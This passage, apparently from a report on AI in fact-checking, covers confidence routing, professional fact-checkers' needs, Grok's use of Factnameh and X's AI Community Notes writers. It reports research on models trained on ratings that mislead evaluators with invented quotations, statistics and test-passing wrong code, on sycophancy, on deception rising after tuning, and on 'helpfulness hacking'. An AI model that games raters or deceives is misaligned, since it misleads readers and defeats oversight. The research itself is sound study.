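In another approach, the AI divided each question into smaller tasks and asked people to complete the ones it was unsure about. This seemed to help with factual research, where people could look up one missing fact at a time, but it failed on every question about deception. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a suspicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI divided the conversation into ten gardening tasks, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct the AI's mistake.

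### Confident mistakes and the work left for people

The same weakness affects routing by confidence, because nobody checks the verdicts above the threshold. In the experiment with 1,918 sentences, the AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The system accepted the other 125 because their confidence scores were above 62%. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

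Confident mistakes can be much more common than this. In one of the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini had to spot AI agents that had secretly sabotaged their work. It was wrong about 40% of the time but remained highly confident. Across the deception tasks, none of the 39 ways of calculating confidence that the researchers tried was much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so raising or lowering the threshold would not have helped.

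As models improve, routing claims to people will probably add less accuracy. If an AI passed only 5% of claims to people, and people were still ten points more accurate on them, overall accuracy would rise by half a point. People might also lose their advantage on those claims. Jain and colleagues still expect people to remain useful for some time, because AI systems can be unexpectedly weak at particular tasks. They also point out that measuring people's contribution will become harder, since researchers need reference labels more reliable than either the people or the AI.

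People can usefully check a random sample of the verdicts that the AI is confident about. At the accuracy in this experiment, 200 such checks should reveal about 15 mistakes. They would show how common mistakes were and whether they involved a particular subject or type of claim, although mistakes outside the sample would remain uncorrected. The platform could then send more claims of that kind to people, whatever the AI's confidence. The people doing these checks should see the evidence without the verdict or its score, since a high score could persuade them to approve mistakes.

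## What professional fact-checkers need from AI

Professional fact-checkers need to be able to defend a verdict as well as get it right, because they publish under their organisation's name, often about politicians or companies that will object. In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, 20.4% of organisations faced lawsuits in 2025, up from 16.4% a year earlier. Raters who check a platform's AI verdicts, by contrast, rarely have to justify their decisions in public.

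### From choosing a claim to correcting it

AI can help with every step of a fact-check, but the fact-checker has something different to answer for at each one.

| Step | What AI can take over | What the fact-checker must defend |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Transcribing speeches, monitoring media, picking out checkable sentences | Why this claim deserves a check, and whether all political sides get equal scrutiny |
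| Looking for earlier fact-checks | Searching archives for the same claim in other words or languages | That the two claims mean the same thing and the old evidence still applies |
| Gathering evidence | Searching long documents, translating, estimating where someone took a picture | That the sources are original, reliable and from the right period |
| Reaching a verdict | Suggesting evidence or objections the team has missed | Each step from the evidence to the conclusion |
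| Writing and publishing | Summaries, copy-editing, video scripts | Every sentence, quotation and link |
| Correcting | Finding people who repeat the claim | The original finding, and any changes to it |

Fact-checkers look for original sources such as court records, official statistics or the person who filmed a video. Many avoid relying on news reports because these add a layer of interpretation. If the information isn't public, they phone an official or an academic, and AI can help them find the right person. Press Gazette reports that journalists at the Associated Press, an American news agency, used the agency's AP Verify tool to trace and contact the person who filmed the Texas floods.

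AI has had more trouble writing the finished article. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) tested QRAFT, a system in which AI agents plan, write and edit a draft. The researchers supplied the claim, the verdict and the evidence, so QRAFT only had to write. Its articles were still considerably worse than those by experts. QRAFT used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. But one fact-checker complained that AI tends to summarise the evidence without arguing why it leads to the verdict.

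Fact-checkers may have to correct their own errors after publication, and some also ask others to correct theirs. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* counts 74 claims that politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified that year. When several MPs repeated a misleading claim about migrant numbers, Full Fact's software found the repeats so that staff could ask each MP for a correction. An MP who gets such a request can reasonably ask to see the evidence.

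### Finding claims without judging them

Full Fact's tools show how much AI can do without giving a verdict. On a typical weekday, they process about a third of a million sentences from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media. A language model labels the type of claim in each sentence and removes those that fact-checkers can't verify, such as predictions. The software sorts the remaining tens of thousands by topic and compares them with claims Full Fact has already checked, and people then do the fact-checking.

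Mistakes at this stage usually do little harm. If the software flags a dull sentence, a fact-checker loses a few seconds. A wrong match could do more damage by attaching an old verdict to a new claim. "Unemployment is at a record high" might be false one year and true the next. But a person can usually spot a bad match by comparing the two claims and their dates, which is much quicker than investigating from scratch. Software is still useful here because the archives are too large to search by hand. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a research competition, tested systems on finding matches across languages in a collection of 206,000 fact-checked claims.

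Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports on more than 25 organisations in the Arab world that tried its tools. Fifteen completed surveys before and after using them. Thirteen said the tools significantly sped up their work, and twelve could fact-check speeches live afterwards, including seven that couldn't before. The number that could extract claims in under an hour a day rose from one to eight.

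These are self-reports from fewer than two-thirds of the users, published by the charity that licenses the software. They show that monitoring became faster but not that verdicts became more accurate. The organisations lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding, and many said their work suffered.

### What ten fact-checkers asked for

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked ten professionals what they would need from an AI fact-checker. Three worked in Poland and the others in Ukraine, Argentina, Zimbabwe, Nigeria, India, Ireland and the United States. Eight belonged to fact-checking organisations, and the other two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously worked for one.

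The fact-checkers mainly wanted to be able to retrace the system's reasoning, including which sources it had searched, what terms it had used and why it had chosen particular evidence. One Polish fact-checker's organisation tells readers which website to open and which page of a database to read. Some interviewees avoided paid AI tools because readers without a subscription could not repeat the check.

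They also wanted the system to point to specific evidence. For a suspicious video, that might mean the exact second when a speaker's lips move unnaturally. A fact-checker could examine that moment and show it to readers.

Finally, they wanted to know what was missing or doubtful. Several did not understand what a confidence percentage meant, and one said a bare score would make him more sceptical. He would find it far more useful to learn that the system's confidence was low because its main source was a scientist with a history of retracted papers. Seven of the ten also wanted to know where the system came from, especially what data it was trained on, so they could judge where it might be biased or have gaps in its knowledge.

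The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe how the model really reached its answer. Some would accept a simplified account that readers could follow. Another worried that the AI might make up a description of its method. Developers could avoid part of this problem if the software automatically recorded its searches and the pages it opened. Fact-checkers could then repeat the searches and check the evidence without knowing what happened inside the model.

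The ten fact-checkers, all interviewed in English in mid-2024, cannot represent the whole profession. The interviews also show what fact-checkers want, but not what would make them more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped ordinary people identify false information but did not help journalists.

### Why a bare verdict is not enough

Full Fact published more than 643 fact-checks in 2025. If it had published verdicts from a system that was right 95% of the time, about 32 would have been wrong, and nobody at the charity would have known which ones. If a politician challenged a verdict, citing the system's average accuracy would be a weak defence.

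A bare verdict is also hard to correct. When a fact-check lists its evidence and reasoning, a critic can point to a misread table or an outdated figure, and the organisation can explain what it got wrong. If the AI returned only "false", the organisation would have to investigate the claim again.

A one-word verdict may also be too crude for a claim that is partly true. Full Fact and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can identify the part that is wrong. One Polish director told Warren and colleagues that labelling claims true or false without explanation would be censorship.

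Human verdicts have to meet the same standard. Some interviewees said that, after years of experience, they sometimes had a gut feeling that a claim was false. They could not publish a verdict based on that feeling, but it gave them a reason to investigate. An unexplained AI verdict can also give them a reason to investigate.

### Research papers without users

Many researchers have designed systems mainly to produce verdicts. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined how 100 highly cited papers described their purpose. Of these, 22% aimed to automate fact-checking fully and 18% to help journalists write fact-checks. A paper could have several aims, and 56% described at least one only vaguely. The most common vague aim, in 31% of papers, was to identify misinformation, with no explanation of what anyone would do next.

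Among the papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classifying claims and only 31% included a search for evidence. Yet the professionals in Warren's interviews considered finding evidence the core of their job.

The papers often did not name an intended user either. They identified who would act on the results about half the time when they described a clear use, but at most 7% of the time when the use was vague. A developer who has not chosen a user can't know whether an explanation should be a one-line summary for someone on a phone or a list of search terms for a fact-checker.

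Schlichtkrull and colleagues read mainly the introductions of highly cited papers, which tend to be older. Current chatbots can search the web, so missing evidence is less of a problem than it was. But a search that finds enough evidence for an ordinary reader may still not find enough for a professional fact-checker to publish.

### How organisations use AI now

Fact-checking organisations have quickly adopted AI for supporting tasks. In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, the share using no AI fell from 20% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025. More than half (55.5%) used it for translation and 30.7% for writing or editing. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to take the lead in their work within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. The survey did not list reaching verdicts as a possible use, so it doesn't show how many organisations use AI to help reach them.

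Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations. Some used ordinary chatbots, while others had built their own systems or launched chatbots that answer the public. They regarded language models as assistants in a process that people lead. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, describes research on 18 organisations' guidelines, which often forbid producing content automatically.

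Human reviewers don't catch every mistake, and they are least likely to catch those in subjects they don't know well. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) followed Norwegian newsrooms through the 2025 parliamentary election. The newsrooms dropped most of their ideas for public-facing AI and used it internally instead. One journalist still published a quiz with errors that came from her use of AI. She said she was not very good at economic policy, and that AI can overlook such things.

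The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes a different kind of trial at the German magazine Der Spiegel, which has a large fact-checking department but cannot check every article. Its experimental tool extracts factual statements from an article before publication, searches for evidence and gives each statement a confidence score. Fact-checkers then investigate the statements with low scores. They could miss false statements that the tool scores highly, as with any system that uses confidence to decide what people check. But catching some errors is an improvement for an article that nobody would otherwise have checked, provided writers don't become less careful because they rely on the tool.

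### Grok and Factnameh

Chatbots can also become the main way people learn what fact-checkers have found. Factnameh, published by ASL19, is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* analyses the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh's work between August 2025 and August 2026.

Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, then 147 times on 28 February and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560 mentions in 17 languages, nearly two-thirds of them from the first two days of the war. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the conflict.

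Some of these replies concerned a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Social media users claimed that footage of the strike came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. But Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* records other replies in which Grok attributed the footage to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and pictures of the victims' graves to Jakarta.

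ASL19 counted mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies but did not measure the replies' accuracy. It also left out replies without a mention, so the analysis cannot show how often Grok ignored a relevant fact-check. The analysis does show that Grok drew heavily on a small organisation's work when demand for answers suddenly rose.

Factnameh may gain influence this way without gaining visitors or money. Only 2.9% of organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network survey had a formal agreement with an AI company, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. PolitiFact reports that three times as many fact-checking outlets closed as opened in 2025.

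Chatbots do not seem to be the main cause so far. Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and 62% of surveyed organisations said their audience grew in 2025. But if people stop visiting or supporting fact-checkers because chatbots pass on their findings, the chatbots will eventually have fewer to pass on. Fact-checkers could block AI companies from collecting their articles, as 14.6% already do, but chatbots might then rely on worse sources. ASL19 instead recommends making fact-checks easier for AI to find, which would help them reach more people but would not pay for the work.

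### Smaller languages and breaking news

Chatbots have much less evidence to draw on in languages with few fact-checkers, and they may not find evidence that exists in another language. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested fact-checking in ten African languages and English. The best retrieval models were poor at matching text across languages, and health documents were harder to find than news or cultural ones. Showing a language model a few examples improved its verdicts by up to 43%, and training it for the task improved accuracy by up to 26%. Developers can therefore fix part of the problem, but not the lack of published evidence.

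Language can also cause problems before the search begins. A Nigerian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools could not understand his accent, so they could miss claims in local speeches and broadcasts, but an Argentine fact-checker praised a transcription tool developed in Argentina. Full Fact likewise had Arab fact-checkers label examples in several dialects when it adapted its software.

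In the first hours of a breaking story, reliable evidence may not exist in any language. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of falling missiles, it answered in English that the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel and in Arabic that the video was linked to Gaza. Fact-checkers can create new evidence by contacting witnesses or comparing a video with satellite images. AI can help them translate a witness's account or identify a landmark, but it needs to tell them when it finds no reliable evidence.

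### When speed matters more

The strongest argument against insisting on full traceability is that most claims would then go unchecked. Even if only 1% of the nearly 1.7 million requests that Renault and colleagues counted on X concerned distinct claims, that would be more than 16,000 claims in eight months, about 26 times as many as Full Fact checked in all of 2025.

Delay also reduces the good a fact-check can do. Suppose 100 false posts each get 100,000 views, 80,000 of them on the first day. A professional fact-check that appears a day later and is always right reaches 2 million of the 10 million views. An immediate AI label that is right 90% of the time gives a correct answer on 9 million views and a wrong one on 1 million. The AI label does more good overall unless a wrong label does at least seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the AI is right only 70% of the time,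 that threshold falls to about 1.7 times.

A quick label is probably worth the risk for an old photograph presented as new, but it may not be for an accusation of a crime. Similarly, many of the fact-checkers in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) were willing to leave simple, low-stakes claims to volunteer schemes such as X's community notes, but wanted professionals to investigate contested or harmful ones. They saw AI as a way to draft notes faster, though many wanted a person to approve each note.

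AI may be able to do more of this work than fact-checkers expected. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that AI-written community notes on X could win approval from people with different political views. This suggests that AI could provide acceptable context on far more posts than volunteers can cover alone, although approval does not establish that the notes were accurate.

A platform can also add a quick label and replace it when a full fact-check appears, as long as it makes clear that the quick label is provisional. For claims that professionals have already checked, matching software can attach the existing article within minutes, which gives the platform both speed and traceability.

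## When systems are trained on what people rate as helpful

A platform that publishes thousands of quick AI fact-checks needs a way to tell good ones from bad. Professionals could not check them all, so X asks volunteers whether each note is helpful. AI companies likewise ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Developers then train models to earn better ratings, so the ratings become a target as well as a measurement.

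### Two ways to earn a better rating

Suppose raters approve 90% of a chatbot's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, they will approve 82% of its answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). The developer could raise approval to 86% by making the chatbot right 90% of the time. But approval would also reach 86% if accuracy stayed at 80% and the wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 70% of them.

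Training on ratings rewards accuracy only as far as raters can detect errors. Correcting a mistake raises an answer's chance of approval only by the difference between the approval rates for right and wrong answers. That difference is 40 percentage points at first, but only 20 once the wrong answers are more convincing. If raters could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, correcting mistakes would not raise approval.

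The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which researchers introduced in 2017. People rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly. Any weakness in the raters' judgement can pass into the reward model and from there into the chatbot.

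One such weakness is a liking for *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes approve flawed, sycophantic answers, and that a model trained to be helpful had become more sycophantic. Other researchers have found that people also approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. A sycophantic fact-checker would be least useful to someone who asks it to confirm a false belief.

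### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind would make models mislead people without anyone intending it. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Another wrote computer programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using one reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and another that had learned from a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. They had too few ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

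Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged work the models produced before and after training. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
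| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the increase. The evaluators did not stop trying either, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

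Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself, starting by defending one option and ending by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent. It supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations and statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In Si and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT, self-contradiction was the most common clue that helped people reject a wrong explanation, and this training seems to have removed that clue without removing the errors.

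The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. These models gave correct answers more often, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore lay in the ratings, not in reinforcement learning itself. Developers can use this remedy when software can check the answers, but few rumours about the news have a known answer to check against.

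The models were small and are now several generations old, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in current chatbots. It also covered only two tasks and gave evaluators little time. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the public feedback companies use comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on an answer.

### Later experiments with trained models

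In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Llama-3-8b made unsupported positive claims more often after training on human feedback. The increase was larger when the model did not know the truth than when it had been told something unfavourable. The equivalent mistake for a fact-checker would be giving a confident verdict when the honest answer was "unsure".

The effect also depends on the model's goal in the conversation. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, whose training includes RLHF. In a conversation about nutrition, where accuracy helped, tuning reduced deception by up to 70%. In one about housing, where misleading the other person could help, tuning increased deception by 32% in a smaller Llama model and by 235% in a larger one. Instruction-tuning involves more than human ratings, so the ratings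 may not account for the whole change.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites further studies in which training on feedback led to manipulation, but also methods that reduced deception by penalising it directly. A developer can therefore add other rewards to correct for what raters miss. To do this for fact-checks, they still need a way to find out which ones are wrong.

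### How X scores a community note

X's Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, is a large fact-checking program that depends on ratings of helpfulness. Contributors write short notes about posts that may mislead, and other contributors rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X does not simply average these ratings, because a large group with one political view could then get any note it liked approved.

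Instead, the software tries to explain every rating with the same formula, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

The baseline μ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and *i*ᵤ how generous this rater tends to be. The last term, the viewpoint match, is positive when the rater's viewpoint (*f*ᵤ) fits the note's (*f*ₙ) and negative when they clash. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. The software infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without anyone entering the raters' politics, and on X the inferred viewpoints line up closely with left and right.

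In an invented example with two notes, the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the viewpoint is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 80 ratings, average 0.9 | 50 ratings, average 0.7 |
| Right-leaning raters | 20 ratings, average 0.1 | 50 ratings, average 0.7 |
| Simple average | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.4 | 0 |
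| **Helpfulness score** | **0.3** | **0.5** |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for right-leaning ones. Note A has the higher average, but the formula attributes much of its support to politics. If X showed notes scoring at least 0.4, only note B would appear. A note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree in order to be shown.

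The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. Suppose the pull has the same effect as adding ten neutral ratings. A note that would otherwise score 0.5 would then score 0.25 after ten ratings and about 0.42 after fifty.

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. The formula works well against errors that flatter one side, because the other side will object. But if a note gives the wrong date for an old photograph and nobody notices, raters of both kinds might give it an average of 0.8. It would then score 0.6, higher than the accurate note B.

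### The proposal for AI writers

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 letting AI write notes but having only people rate them. They also suggested training the AI on the ratings. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, calculate the helpfulness score those ratings would produce, and use that score as the reward.

The researchers recognised the main danger, which they called "helpfulness hacking". An AI trained to maximise the helpfulness score might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong, and more capable models could assemble better-looking evidence for them. They also worried that notes would converge on one bland, inoffensive style, and that volunteers would have too many notes to rate.

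One of their remedies was to have two AIs debate each note, one attacking it and the other defending it, so that raters could judge the arguments. This may help less than they hoped, because when Jain and colleagues showed raters a debate between two AI outputs, the raters' accuracy did not clearly improve.

### How people rated 1,614 AI notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT report on one they ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The study compared 1,614 of these notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

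Raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The gap was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post usually gave them the same rating, but when the ratings differed, they favored the AI note 54.4% of the time.

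Raters can also attach tags to explain their ratings. The first two rows below cover raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful. The other rows cover raters who rated it "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
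| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

AI notes did better on sourcing and tone, but raters who marked a note "not helpful" called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes. The 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. AI notes also received fewer "not helpful" ratings, so the share of all raters who thought them incorrect may have been slightly lower than for human notes.

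The tags are opinions, and the study did not independently check whether the notes were accurate. Some raters may call a correct note incorrect because they dislike its conclusion, and others may miss an error. The ratings therefore show that AI can write notes that people across much of the political spectrum find helpful, but not whether those notes are more or less accurate than human ones.

Li and Bakker did find some evidence beyond opinion that the AI cited more reliable sources. In an existing set of website reliability ratings, the AI's sources averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for human writers' sources. But a reliable source is only useful if it supports the note, and the audit of Google's AI Overviews found little connection between a source's credibility and how accurately the summary represented it.

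Despite their better ratings, only 13.1% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, which lowered their scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes, 0.21 to 0.18.

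Other data look better for AI writers in general. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, covers 31,464 AI notes from seven months and finds that 18.0% appeared publicly, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a final decision, raters found 88.8% of the AI ones helpful and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street treats this helpfulness rate as a measure of quality, but it comes from the same ratings that decide which notes appear, so it cannot show whether those ratings are sound.

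### X's own AI writer

X's own team now runs the largest AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 their Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown publicly, while using only 22% of ratings. For 42% of posts with a public note, no person had proposed one, so raters had no human-written note to compare with the AI's.

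The team tuned nearly every stage of the system so that its notes would earn helpful status. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and drops most of the rest. A standard version of Grok and a version trained on what people previously found helpful each write up to three drafts. Another model picks one draft from each set, the one raters seem most likely to approve, and a further model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to be rated helpful.

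After submitting a note, the system checks the note's ratings every minute and can delete it after only three ratings if they look bad enough. This saves volunteers' time and presumably removes many poor notes, but it could also remove an accurate note that its first few raters disliked.

Some of the filters do look for factual problems. One compares images in the post with screenshots of the sources, and rejects a note that says a picture is old unless a source contains the same picture. But the evaluation reports how many notes succeeded, how quickly they appeared and how many ratings they used, none of which measures accuracy directly.

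X's quotas give outside developers the same target. An AI writer's *hit rate* is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the number of notes that count. At a hit rate of 10%, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500. If every note gets enough ratings to count, doubling the hit rate increases the net number of helpful notes from 5 a day to 100. The average hit rate for human writers is about 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day.

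The quotas keep developers from flooding volunteers with poor notes, and they reward accuracy whenever raters notice errors. The risk is that raters will miss some errors. Suppose AI writers submit 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones. X would show 180 accurate notes and 5 inaccurate ones, so 97% of the public notes would be accurate.

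If training made the inaccurate notes as convincing as the accurate ones, X would show 20 of them, and the share of public notes that are accurate would fall to 90%. The number of public notes would rise from 185 to 200, and the hit rate would also rise. This would count as an improvement by the platform's own measures, and the quotas would allow the writers to submit more notes. No one has shown that this is happening, but if it were, no one could tell from the published measures.

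### Asking raters for reasons

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. A written suggestion gives the model more information than a rating because it can point to a specific error, such as a wrong date or a misread source. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

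Raters found the revised notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Grok adopted suggestions more often when they came with verifiable information such as a link. But notes did not improve more when the adopted suggestions were verifiable, which is consistent with raters judging how a note reads without checking its evidence. This result comes from only 285 revisions, so it is tentative.

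Of the suggestions, 48.8% contained nothing verifiable. The people who rated these notes were more politically polarised than other raters, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes. A model trained on their feedback would learn what this unusually active group wants, which may differ from what ordinary readers need.

Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. They attracted fewer raters, and only 40.9% of the people who had rated the first version returned to rate the second. Each revision therefore had to win over a largely different group of people.

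### Mistakes by AI note writers

The best-known mistake spread before raters had reached a decision. In October 2025 the broadcaster MSNBC posted genuine footage of a large crowd in Boston at the No Kings protests. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying the video was from 2017. X never approved the note, but according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of it circulated and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

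Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that the bot had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. It eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake.

The same Columbia Journalism Review article describes an AI note that said a September 2025 incident happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, and another that called him a "private citizen". Raters blocked both. The errors were easy to spot because nearly every rater would have known who the president was.

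In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young says his early system showed "far too many mediocre/bad notes" and warns that language models often invent web addresses. He had the software open each link and check that the page supported the note, then added filters to screen out posts that needed no correction.

Raters still often complain that notes are unneeded. R Street found that 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes carried the "not needed" tag, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note gave the correct origin of a character in a meme, but the post was a joke. Another correctly placed a public figure at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Raters may be right to reject such notes even though they are accurate.

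Raters caught most of these documented mistakes. That is partly a good sign, but journalists would also be more likely to miss an error that convinced raters from both sides, so we cannot tell from a list of known mistakes how many inaccurate notes X has shown.

### Accurate notes that never appear

The need for agreement also keeps accurate notes from appearing. In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update to the count. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted about fifty notes that tried to correct this plainly false claim, none of which won enough agreement to appear.

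The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a similar problem before the November midterms. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election posts it examined had no public note, and only 13 had one.

AI writers might fill this gap, since they can write quickly and keep a neutral tone. DiResta built one for the midterms and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Many official election websites block automated visitors, so her software often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published. Even then, an accurate, neutral note could fail to win agreement.

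A writer that depends on a high hit rate also has a reason to avoid such subjects. After fifty failed notes on one rumour, another would probably fail too, and it could use up quota needed for notes with a better chance of success. The Community Writer's first filter favours posts that are likely to receive a helpful note, so it may pass over some of the partisan falsehoods that most need correcting. Miller and colleagues did not measure this effect.

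### The case for leaving the decision to raters

Supporters of AI notes can reply that people still decide which notes appear. The Community Writer uses the same public tools as any other AI writer, and its notes are scored the same way. X also publishes the notes and ratings for anyone to study. An AI company that trained a chatbot on private ratings and released it directly would offer the public far less protection.

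Agreement between people who usually disagree is also harder to manufacture than a high average rating. A writer cannot succeed by flattering one side, and like-minded raters have limited power to push a note through. De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can still manipulate the system. But a volunteer who spots a mistake can say so or propose a better note, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators could not do.

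Miller and colleagues also cite direct evidence of accuracy in a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is impressive for volunteers working on a contentious subject. But the study appeared more than a year before X admitted AI writers, and vaccines have unusually good scientific sources, so the result doesn't show how accurate an AI note is about a video posted an hour ago.

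Too much caution would also do harm. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and report that the daily number of helpful notes has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. If most of those notes are accurate, removing the AI writers would leave many more false posts uncorrected.

Measuring accuracy separately would be better. Fact-checkers could examine a random sample of public notes each month without knowing who or what wrote them. A sample of 200 would contain about 6 errors if 97% of notes were accurate, and about 20 if accuracy had fallen to 90%. X could then lower the quotas of writers whose approved notes turned out to be wrong, so that a convincing error would reduce a writer's quota more than an unpopular one.

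## How long-term use affects people's own judgement

An accurate community note helps people judge the post it is attached to. Someone who reads AI fact-checks every day for a year might get better at judging claims on their own, for instance by learning how to trace an old photograph. But they might also get worse at it, or stop noticing when the AI is wrong.

### Less practice and rarer mistakes

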